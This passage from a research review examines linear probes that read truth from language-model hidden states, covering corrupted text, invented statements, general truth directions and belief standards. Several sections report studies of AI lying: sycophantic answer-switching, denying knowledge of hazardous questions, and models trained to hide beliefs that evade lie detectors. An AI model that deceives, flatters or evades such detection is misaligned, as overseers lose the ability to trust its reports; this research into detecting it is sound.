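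Comparing the sizes of the slopes is harder. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 on two datasets, while perplexity rises from 10 to 30 on one and from 10 to 50 on the other. The drop in AUROC is the same, but the first slope is twice as steep. The steep slopes on MMLU may therefore partly reflect a smaller rise in perplexity.

A flat slope can also be misleading. Gemma 3 4B's linear probe had slopes of 0.00 on all four datasets, with standard errors of 0.00. A very robust probe would produce that result, but so would one that never learned to separate the original statements. Similarly, Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original text, too close to chance (0.5) to fall much further.

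### Is the text still true?

A typo can change whether a sentence is true. In "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", replacing the last character with a 7 makes the sentence false, but its label stays "true", so a probe that judged the new sentence correctly would be marked wrong. Five edits at random positions in this 34-character sentence have about a 14% chance of hitting the digit.

The punctuation test avoids most of this problem because it leaves every letter and digit in place. AUROC still fell as perplexity rose, and it did the same when the words were reordered but not replaced, so changed meanings can't explain the whole decline. But inserting a symbol every five characters also splits words into unusual tokens, so the model may no longer recognize the names. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users would rarely type such text, and used it to push statements far from the training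 data.

Perplexity cannot separate unfamiliar phrasing from damaged text, because both raise it. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity against how often each six-token sequence in the True-False sentences occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Perplexity in OLMo 7B Instruct correlated at −0.69 with the logarithm of the average count, and AUROC was higher for versions with more common sequences. This supports perplexity as a measure of distance from the training data, but it doesn't separate unfamiliar phrasing from damaged text, since a typo also makes a sequence rare.

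Translating the True-False sentences barely changed their perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B but sharply reduced the neural network's AUROC, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity cannot be the only cause of lower AUROC. Translation errors may explain the drop. Bürger and colleagues' classifiers transferred well from English to German, so the result may depend heavily on the language or the quality of the translation.

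Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the new probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on negated sentences came from the trained probes, not the hidden states. However, if every training sentence contains "not", a probe can learn that a strong association means "false" in this dataset, and so succeed even if the model ignores the word. P(True) isn't trained on new labels, so it can't learn that reversal, and its AUROC did fall on negated sentences.

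### Is the probe or the hidden state at fault?

A new probe also needs enough training data, and each True-False probe had about 5,000 sentences. If the changed text makes the difference between true and false statements smaller relative to other variation, a probe needs more examples to find it. A lower AUROC could then mean that the information is still there but harder to learn.

P(True) is the best control for a shortage of training data, because it involves no training on the changed statements. It also declined, so a shortage cannot explain the whole result, but the comparison between model sizes suggests that it is part of the explanation.

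| Model | AUROC on original True-False | Slope, neural network | Slope, linear probe | Slope, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

The largest model looks the most brittle when measured with the trained probes but the most robust when measured with P(True). The 70B model has 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, twice as many as the 8B model, so its linear probe has more weights than training sentences, which makes it easier for the probe to fit noise. Differences in how much perplexity rose could also contribute, but they would affect P(True) in the same way.

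The choice of layer may also make the decline look worse. Haller and colleagues used the original text to choose the best of several layers for each model, then read that layer for every changed version. A model may need more layers to work out a misspelled name, in which case the information would appear in a later layer. Poulis and colleagues' results on negation show that a probe's performance can change a lot from one layer to another.

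Another possibility is that the model didn't know the facts. To test this, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the MMLU questions the model had answered correctly. AUROC was higher but declined at a similar rate. The neural network's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions, and P(True)'s slope was −0.67, compared with −0.59. These figures come from a separate analysis and aren't comparable with those in the first table. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but missing knowledge is not the main reason for the decline.

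### Some topics decline faster

Haller and colleagues also compared all 57 MMLU topics in Llama 3.1 8B, using the neural network.

| Topic | AUROC on original text | Slope | Average length of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 22 |
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 27 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 22 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 238 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 111 |

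They had expected topics with more familiar wording to hold up better, but found no such relationship. World history, for example, has a lower average perplexity than sociology but a much steeper slope. They infer that training on more text about a topic does little to make a model's knowledge of it robust.

Item length may explain some of these differences more simply. Five typos corrupt a much larger share of a 22-word question than of one with a long passage attached, so they raise its perplexity more. The longer items therefore have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC. Virology's nearly flat slope isn't evidence of robust knowledge either, because its AUROC could fall by only 0.09 before reaching chance.

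Together, the experiments give good evidence that truth becomes harder to read from hidden states when the text is corrupted. Haller and colleagues go further and suggest that models learn shallow knowledge tied to its usual wording. Natural paraphrases would test that claim better, but the researchers left them out because they are hard to generate automatically.

### Invented cities and famous fictional ones

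A statement can also be unfamiliar because it mentions things a model has not seen. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, first posted in November 2025) varied this kind of familiarity in statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, it included two kinds that are neither. "Fictional" statements mention names from well-known stories, and "synthetic" statements mention program-generated names that a web search did not find.

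They measured familiarity by the average probability a model gave to the tokens in the important names or terms. The table shows familiarity for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column shows the distance between each group's hidden states and those of true statements, averaged over 16 models. This distance is how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match the distribution in the other.

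| Type | Example | Familiarity | Distance from true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India. | 0.236 | |
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. | 0.229 | 0.40 |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. | 0.167 | 2.28 |
| Synthetic | Norminsk is in Jamoates. | 0.022 | 0.58 |

Synthetic statements are by far the least familiar, yet their hidden states are much closer to those of true statements than those of fictional statements are, so familiarity does not explain these distances. The program built the synthetic names from letter patterns in real names, so the model may process Norminsk as an obscure real city, while Bikini Bottom brings up associations with a cartoon.

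Familiarity also barely differs between true and false statements, so it cannot explain their separation. Association still could, because the familiarity measure averages over all the tokens in the names and can miss a weak link between a city and a country.

### What happens when the labels change

Dies and colleagues then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the probe's labels. The original probe separated true statements from everything else. They refitted it twice, once with synthetic statements also labelled true and once with fictional statements also labelled true. Each time, they counted "retractions", true test statements that the original probe accepted and the refitted one rejected. As a control, they did the same with random vectors that had the same average and spread as real hidden states.

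The linear probe combined the hidden states of several tokens. The table gives retractions as a share of all true test statements, across the 21 models in the revised version of the study.

| Items relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, modelled on real names | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Synthetic, modelled on fictional names | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Fictional | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
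| Random vectors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

These figures give little support to Dies and colleagues' conclusion that unfamiliar content destabilizes a model's beliefs the most. For cities, fictional statements caused more retractions than synthetic ones. For drugs and words, synthetic statements caused about as many retractions as random vectors, which have no meaning.

An earlier version of the study reported a far larger effect, in which synthetic statements caused 32.7% of true statements about words to be retracted. In the later version, the number of retractions fell from 3,233 to between 522 and 586 even though the number of models rose from 16 to 21, so the result must depend strongly on details of the experiment other than the number of models.

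The effect of relabelling also depends on the probe. When random vectors were relabelled as true, the difference-of-averages probe that Marks and Tegmark used stopped classifying 32% of true statements about cities as true, 49% of those about drugs and 73% of those about words. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the method, since adding a distant group of points to the "true" class moves its average.

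Refitting any probe leaves the model's hidden states unchanged, so a retraction does not reflect a change in the model. The refitted probe has to separate "true or invented" statements from everything else, and it puts some true statements on the wrong side. A retraction shows that those statements were hard to separate from the rest under the new labels.

The effects were larger when Dies and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the probe. They put 100 synthetic or fictional statements before asking whether a true statement was correct. In the version with 16 models, models withdrew up to 36.3% of their earlier "true" judgements, and synthetic statements had the largest effect. This tests how easily context changes a model's answer, which can't be determined from its hidden states without that context.

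Many of the statements that flipped were doubtful for other reasons. Dies and colleagues grouped them by their hidden states and used a language model to describe each group. Common themes were ambiguous place names, such as Lima in Ohio, treatments that were only nearly correct, such as morphine for colic, and rare words, such as "nard". Such statements probably already lie close to the probe's boundary, so a small shift can change their label.

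## Is there a general truth direction that narrowly trained probes miss?

When a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, the hidden states may still contain a truth direction that works on both. The probe may have learned a different direction because that direction separated true from false statements in its training data at least as well as the shared one.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every dataset. The second is 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in dataset A, but in dataset B it is 3 or −3 at random. On A, subtracting the average false state from the average true state gives the direction (1, 3), because the second number is as reliable as the first there. On B, true statements score 10 or −8 along this direction and false ones score 8 or −10, so the AUROC is only 0.75. A probe that used only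 the first number would have an AUROC of 1 on both datasets.

Failed transfer between two datasets shows that a particular probe doesn't generalize, but it is evidence against a shared truth direction only if a better search also fails to find one. One way to improve the search is to try different layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes inverted on negated sentences in early layers and recovered in the middle ones. Another is to train on many datasets at once, which makes a feature that tracks truth in only one of them less useful to the probe.

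### Training on 41 datasets

Liu and colleagues tried this in 2024. They collected 49 datasets and trained probes on 41 of them, which covered 14 kinds of task. They used the other eight to test transfer to three new kinds of task (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). The table gives the average accuracy on these eight datasets for LLaMA2-7b-chat, where guessing gives 50%.

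| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on TruthfulQA only | 54% |
| Difference of averages, trained on TruthfulQA only | 51% |
| Logistic regression, trained on 41 datasets | 69% |
| Difference of averages, trained on 41 datasets | 70% |
| Probability of the answer | 61% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is right | 65% |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA were 82% and 77% accurate on new questions from that dataset, so they had learned something, but it hardly applied elsewhere.

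Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues trained probes on more kinds of task. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less. Probes trained on 10 examples per dataset, or about 410 in total, did about as well as probes trained on up to 800 per dataset.

An accuracy of 70% is modest for a "universal" hyperplane. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. When the researchers added training examples from the eight test datasets, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 69% to 79%, and on XSum, a set of news summaries, from 64% to 90%. The shared direction may miss much of what the model represents about these texts, or the extra examples may have taught the probe shortcuts. A shortcut is plausible for XSum because GPT-4 probably wrote the false summaries, and a probe could learn to recognize its style.

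Liu and colleagues selected attention heads from different layers and fitted a linear classifier to their concatenated outputs. Probes on the layers' ordinary hidden states were at least 3 points less accurate. The result therefore supports a shared boundary across several parts of the model more than a truth direction at one layer.

In Mistral-7b, the difference-of-averages probe reached 77%. In LLaMA2-13b-chat it reached 74%, but simply asking that model gave 73%.

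### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that some truth directions work for all kinds of statement, some for a few, and some for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of these directions.

Their main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built datasets for five types of truth:

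- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Paris is the capital of France"
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, in which the assistant labels an action as wrong or not wrong

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and maths questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, as it did in 8.5% of cases, they counted the new answer as a lie.

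In the other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, Azaria and Mitchell's sentences follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects false statements, so a true one counts as a lie.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | New items from that dataset | above 0.95 |
| One type of truth | Other types of truth | high, for example 0.99 from definitional to empirical |
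| One type of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Types of truth | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | New items from each dataset | close to the best single-dataset probe |

The last row is the main evidence for a general direction. Probes trained on ordinary statements almost completely missed both kinds of lie, but a single linear probe could work on all the datasets once its training data covered them.

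But the labels of the expectation-inverted dataset make it hard to call this a truth direction.

| Instruction | Statement | Fact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | Paris is in France. | true | honest |
| Tell me a fact | Paris is in Italy. | false | lie |
| Pretend to be dishonest | Paris is in France. | true | lie |
| Pretend to be dishonest | Paris is in Italy. | false | honest |

A perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 1 on the top pair and 0 on the bottom pair. To classify all four cases correctly, the joint probe must use a feature that depends on both the statement and the instruction, much as the polarity-sensitive direction depends on both truth and "not". Under the dishonest instruction, the ordinary probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, so their scores tracked neither the facts nor the labels.

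The high transfer among the types of truth also needs checking, because it may come partly from shared wording. For four of the types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made them false, sometimes by inserting "not" and sometimes by changing a number or a name. "Not" should therefore be more common in the false statements of all four types. A wording-only classifier, like those Garg trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, would show how much this cue contributes to the transfer.

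### Comparing probes by their scores

Azizian and colleagues had taken low cosines between probes as a sign that tasks have separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues replaced the plain cosine with one that accounts for how the hidden states vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Here w_A is a probe trained on another dataset, w_B is a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which shows how much each number in the hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together. This measure is called the Mahalanobis cosine, or covariance-weighted cosine.

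The formula gives the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the same test items. In it, w_A·Σw_A is the variance of probe A's scores, and w_A·Σw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers that vary independently. In the first case below, as in the earlier three-number example, the probes' weights differ only on a number that hardly varies. In the second case, the probes' weights look similar, but the second number varies so much that it largely determines probe A's scores.

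| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the two numbers | 100 and 0.01 | 1 and 100 |
| Probe A | (1, 4) | (1, 0.5) |
| Probe B | (1, −4) | (1, 0) |
| Plain cosine | (1 − 16)/17 = −0.88 | 1/√1.25 = 0.89 |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | (100 − 0.16)/(100 + 0.16) = 0.997 | 1/√(1 + 25) = 0.20 |

In the second case, the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second number is bell-shaped noise. Probe B separates the statements perfectly, while probe A has an AUROC of only 0.61 despite a plain cosine of 0.89.

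In a linear fit across pairs of datasets, the covariance-weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Hidden states in this model have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the effective number in their data is below 200. The plain cosine weights all 8,192 equally, and it was close to zero even for some pairs of datasets with nearly perfect transfer.

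*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the spread within each group. If the groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves, then:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2), and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The second formula also requires that some probe can separate the test items well.

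| s | Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

Both quantities rise quickly and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The line bends if one group is much larger than the other, if even the best probe separates the test data poorly, or if probe B comes from the difference of averages.

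The measure is less useful for predicting transfer than its R² of 0.98 suggests. Computing it requires probe B, which needs labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those can measure transfer directly. Probe B is also almost always right in these experiments, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as agreeing with the labels. The result is more useful for correcting conclusions drawn from low plain cosine similarities.

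### Erasing and steering truth directions

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from every hidden state, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each had high accuracy in every domain. The first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. If several perpendicular directions are all general, there is no unique direction for truth.

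They then deleted these directions along with others that only some domains shared. Probes trained on a single domain could still separate true from false in that domain, but most were near chance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues interpret the directions these probes learned as domain-specific truth directions. But a direction that works in only one dataset could also be a shortcut, such as a pattern in how Gemini wrote false definitions. Testing on new items from the same dataset cannot rule this out.

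Another experiment used LEACE, which removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. After the researchers erased one type of truth, new probes trained on that type performed no better than chance. Probes for the other types stayed nearly perfect on their own data but transferred to some domains and failed on others. To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted a model of how much capacity each possible group of domains shares. The model assigned most of the capacity to groups of three to six domains, and relatively little to directions shared by all domains or specific to one domain.

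To test whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses these directions, the researchers steered its activations along them on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. Steering along general directions lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the odds by about 7%.

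These effects are small, and the test favours directions learned from factual statements. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model relies on the direction that best predicts truth across domains. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the model's output.

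### One general direction or several narrow ones?

A sum of narrow directions can look like a general truth direction. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, each of which indicates truth in one domain and is 0 in the others.

| Domain | True statement | False statement | Score from the probe (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 or −1 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 1 or −1 |
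| Medicine | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 |

A probe trained only on geography or only on arithmetic fails on the other subject. A probe trained on both learns the direction (1, 1, 0) and classifies both perfectly, although the hidden states contain no shared truth feature. Only a test on medicine, which the probe was not trained on, shows that it has not found a general truth direction.

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new items from domains it had trained on, so its success is consistent with either a shared feature or a sum of narrow ones. Their comparison between models before and after chat training comes closer to a test on an unseen domain. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and only 0.62 after it. Chat training seems to make the model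 represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, although in Qwen models this effect appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) held out entire datasets of lies. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and six datasets: five of lies and honest answers the model had produced, and one of statements paired with honest and dishonest instructions.

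| Training data | Test data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | New items from that dataset | 0.983 |
| One dataset | The other five | 0.732 |
| Five datasets together | The sixth | 0.850 |
| Five datasets together | The sixth, leaving out the hardest test | 0.915 |

Training one probe on five datasets closed about 47% of the gap between transfer from a single dataset and performance on familiar data. The averages imply that this joint probe was close to chance on the hardest test, in which the model denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Most lies in that dataset deny knowledge and most honest answers do not, so checking whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. The joint probe evidently did not learn this cue from the other datasets.

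A probe may also transfer well to unseen lies for reasons other than detecting truth. Al Zami and colleagues computed directions from role-play by subtracting the average hidden state for one group of characters from the average for another. With the hardest dataset excluded, a direction based on honest and deceptive characters scored 0.917, about the same as the joint probe. A direction based on sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters, none of them deceptive, scored 0.936. The datasets may therefore share a difference in manner that a joint probe can learn.

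Liu and colleagues' held-out tasks give similar evidence for statements and supplied answers. The joint probe's accuracy of about 70% on these tasks is too high for a sum of directions that each work only in their own domain. But directions shared by several domains would also produce this accuracy, and adding training tasks would make it more likely that one overlaps with the test task. A stronger test would leave out each domain in turn, including sycophancy, and compare the joint probe with one trained on the omitted domain. Success would show that the joint probe generalizes beyond its training domains, though it might still miss some new kinds of falsehood.

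### How a truth direction could arise

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it would develop a truth direction only if representing truth helped with that task. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that it helps because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After reading that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model should give a higher probability to the claim that the Earth is flat.

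They looked for this pattern in news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as would be expected if the labels were independent. This is weak support, because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. For example, the resignation in "He did not resign" is a "false" event even if the sentence is correct.

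The theoretical part uses a much simpler world. Each training example has two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the model should be less confident that the second will be right. With many possible attributes, tracking whether the example is true reduces the average prediction loss on the second attribute by:

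H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

The benefit is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model is a one-layer transformer. Attention adds the attribute the model has memorized for the subject and subtracts the stated attribute. If the two match, they cancel out.

A simplified version uses only three numbers: a constant, one for Paris and one for Rome. The last column shows each state divided by its length, as in the model's normalization step.

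| Text | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Italy, Rome | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| France, Rome | (1, 1, −1) | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| Italy, Paris | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |

Before normalization, the true pairs lie exactly halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate true from false. Normalization shrinks the false states because they are longer. The first number is then 1 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this for their model.

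This mechanism depends on memorized facts, and memorization came first in the training runs. With 512 subjects and 99% true examples, a one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but true and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on English sentences about a single relation, such as where people work, showed the same order.

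Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for signs of this process in pretrained models. When false sentences preceded a factual prompt, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer a lower probability. After two false sentences, the probability was roughly a fifth of what it was after true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false hidden states tended to raise the probability again. This is consistent with the model tracking the truth of earlier text and using it in later predictions.

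They also examined Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released copies from different points in training. A probe predicted whether the earlier statements in a prompt were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here the probe improved while the model was still learning facts, so the two phases overlapped. The researchers suggest that the overlap occurs because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. They found no evidence that normalization made truth linearly separable in Pythia. Instead, the signal grew gradually over many layers, so a larger model may compute it differently.

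The theory also does not explain a general truth direction. The simplified world has only one relation, and the researchers trained each small English model on one relation at a time. They left transfer between relations for later work.

In this model, "truth" means agreement with the attribute that appears most often with the subject in the training data. A probe for it would therefore depend on recalled associations, but it would detect whether the text agrees with them, not just how strong they are.

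### When the recalled answer is itself wrong

If a model judges a statement by comparing it with what it recalls, a wrong answer that came from recall will pass the comparison. For example, a model that wrongly recalls Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace would accept the statement that he was born there. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a finding of any of these studies.

| Text | Recalled attribute | Comparison | Fact |
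|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's statement: Paris is in France. | France | match | true |
| Researcher's statement: Obama was born in Paris. | Chicago | mismatch | false |
| Model's answer: Obama was born in Chicago. | Chicago | match | false |
| Researcher's statement: Obama was born in Honolulu. | Chicago | mismatch | true |

This would explain why statement probes can work where answer probes fail. Researchers usually make a statement false by inserting a value from elsewhere, which is unlikely to match what the model recalls. When the model writes the answer itself, the stated and recalled values often have the same source, in which case comparing them doesn't reveal an error. This should happen with associated hallucinations.

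Several earlier results fit this account. Bao and colleagues' statement probe rejected only about 35% of a model's wrong trivia answers. Lu's transferred directions usually ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected, matching the order of the last two rows of the table.

Answer probes can still succeed in other ways. If the model recalls little about a subject, a probe can detect the weak recall without comparing the answer with what the model recalls. If the model samples an unlikely answer, that answer may conflict with what it recalls, which could help explain how Orgad and colleagues' probe chose well among 30 answers to the same question. Ruscio and Thompson's experiments suggest that a model may hold several candidate answers at once, and a comparison with more than one of them could give a mixed signal.

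A direct test would use associated hallucinations. Researchers could write the model's wrong answer and the correct answer to each question as separate statements, then score both with a statement probe trained on other facts. The probe should usually score the wrong statement higher if it relies on comparison with recall, and the correct statement higher if it detects truth independently of recall.

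## What do probe results show about what a model knows?

Some researchers treat an accurate probe as evidence that a model knows which statements are true, while others treat a probe's failure on new datasets as evidence that the model has no general knowledge of truth. Each conclusion relies on a premise that the probe's score alone can't support.

### From an accurate probe to a model that knows

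The first argument has three premises:

1. A probe separates true statements from false ones that were not in its training data.
2. It succeeds because it detects the model's representation of truth.
3. A model that represents truth in this way knows which statements are true.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because any feature that correlates with truth in the test data would produce the same score. The best evidence for this premise is a probe that transfers between datasets in a way other features cannot easily explain. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probe for number comparisons classified 97% of translations correctly, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than guessing.

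The evidence against premise 2 comes from cases where a character's beliefs conflict with the facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had three language models play such characters, including a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. A probe should flag these characters' false claims if it detects factual truth, but not if it detects what the character believes. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag false claims reliably, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the role-play instructions.

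Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to other tasks. In earlier tests where a prompt induced the lying, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did better on more capable models. All three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A fourth detector, which judged the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

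Premise 3 needs separate evidence because an accurate probe's direction may have little effect on the model's output, as Marks and Tegmark's interventions showed. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model may use a feature even when a probe for it fails.

### Why a model might track truth, or something close to it

Some sceptics reject the first argument because they think a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot know anything. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they compare this to evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model trained only to predict text could also track the truth, because doing so improves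 its predictions. They present this as a serious possibility that researchers should test.

But training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking any property that helps with prediction, and several of these properties are close to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include "true and easily verifiable online" and "believed by most Westerners". "Commonly asserted" would be another.

| Statement | True | Commonly asserted |
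|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | no |
| Humans use only 10% of their brains. | no | yes |

Researchers need statements whose truth is settled to train a probe, and the properties almost always agree on those statements, as in the top two rows. Researchers can easily add negated sentences to a dataset, but it is much harder for them to remove every property that correlates with truth.

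Contrast-consistent search requires consistent outputs, but this does not solve the problem either. If most Westerners believe a statement, most will reject its negation, so the property "believed by most Westerners" is also roughly consistent. The property "true in a particular imaginary world" can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the facts.

### From failed transfer to a model without general knowledge

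The second argument also has three premises:

1. A probe trained on one dataset fails on another.
2. If the model represented truth in the same way in both datasets, the probe would have transferred.
3. A model with no shared representation of truth has no general knowledge of truth.

Premise 2 matters most here too, and it has clear counterexamples. Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction and the probes trained on 41 datasets both worked where narrower probes had failed, so a broader search found something the narrower probes had missed.

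Premise 2 is more plausible when the broader search also fails, as it did when Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh. But their main results come from one layer of one model.

Premise 3 is doubtful even if premise 2 holds. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Such a model might answer both geography and arithmetic questions correctly, even though a probe trained on one subject would fail on the other. To find out whether a model knows arithmetic, researchers should also ask it arithmetic questions.

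### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree. The table applies them to the difference-of-averages probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on city sentences and their negations in LLaMA-2-13B.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence for this probe |
|---|---|---|
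| Accuracy | The probe is right about statements the model should know. | It scored 0.96 on negated translations, compared with 0.50 for a classifier using only the wording. |
| Coherence | Its outputs are consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. | It handled negations of a new kind of statement. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the hidden states works across subjects. | It transferred from cities to translations. |
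| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to output. | Adding its direction closed 85% of the gap between false and true translations. |

A probe's accuracy can be measured only on questions with known answers, which rules out many that people would most like to ask, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Scoring by accuracy also counts a probe as wrong when it correctly reads a model's false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to establish a method on true beliefs before extending it to false ones.

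The negation result in the table covers only part of the coherence condition. A coherent probe should also give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". If it works on two sentences separately, it should also work when "and" joins them.

Uniformity is also only partly established, because cities and translations are just two subjects. A direction that reverses from one subject to another would fail this condition, even if it lay along the same line. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore treat the differing directions for statements about cities and their negations as weak evidence against uniformity. But the condition depends on the available methods, so a probe that switched layers could still count as uniform if researchers could predict which layer to read for each kind of statement.

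Use is the hardest condition to test. The 85% effect is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because the direction for probable text had an effect of 70%. The experiment also measured only whether the model labelled statements TRUE or FALSE.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and a researcher pushes its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation affects its advice as well as its true/false judgments. The result would still be hard to interpret in general, because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs, and accurate beliefs also help a model that is trying to deceive someone.

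### Stored, retrievable and registered

"The model knows the answer" can mean three things. A model that outputs "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace may still have "Honolulu" stored. It may also be able to retrieve "Honolulu" when the question is worded differently. And its hidden states may encode that "Chicago" is wrong, whether or not the model has stored the right answer.

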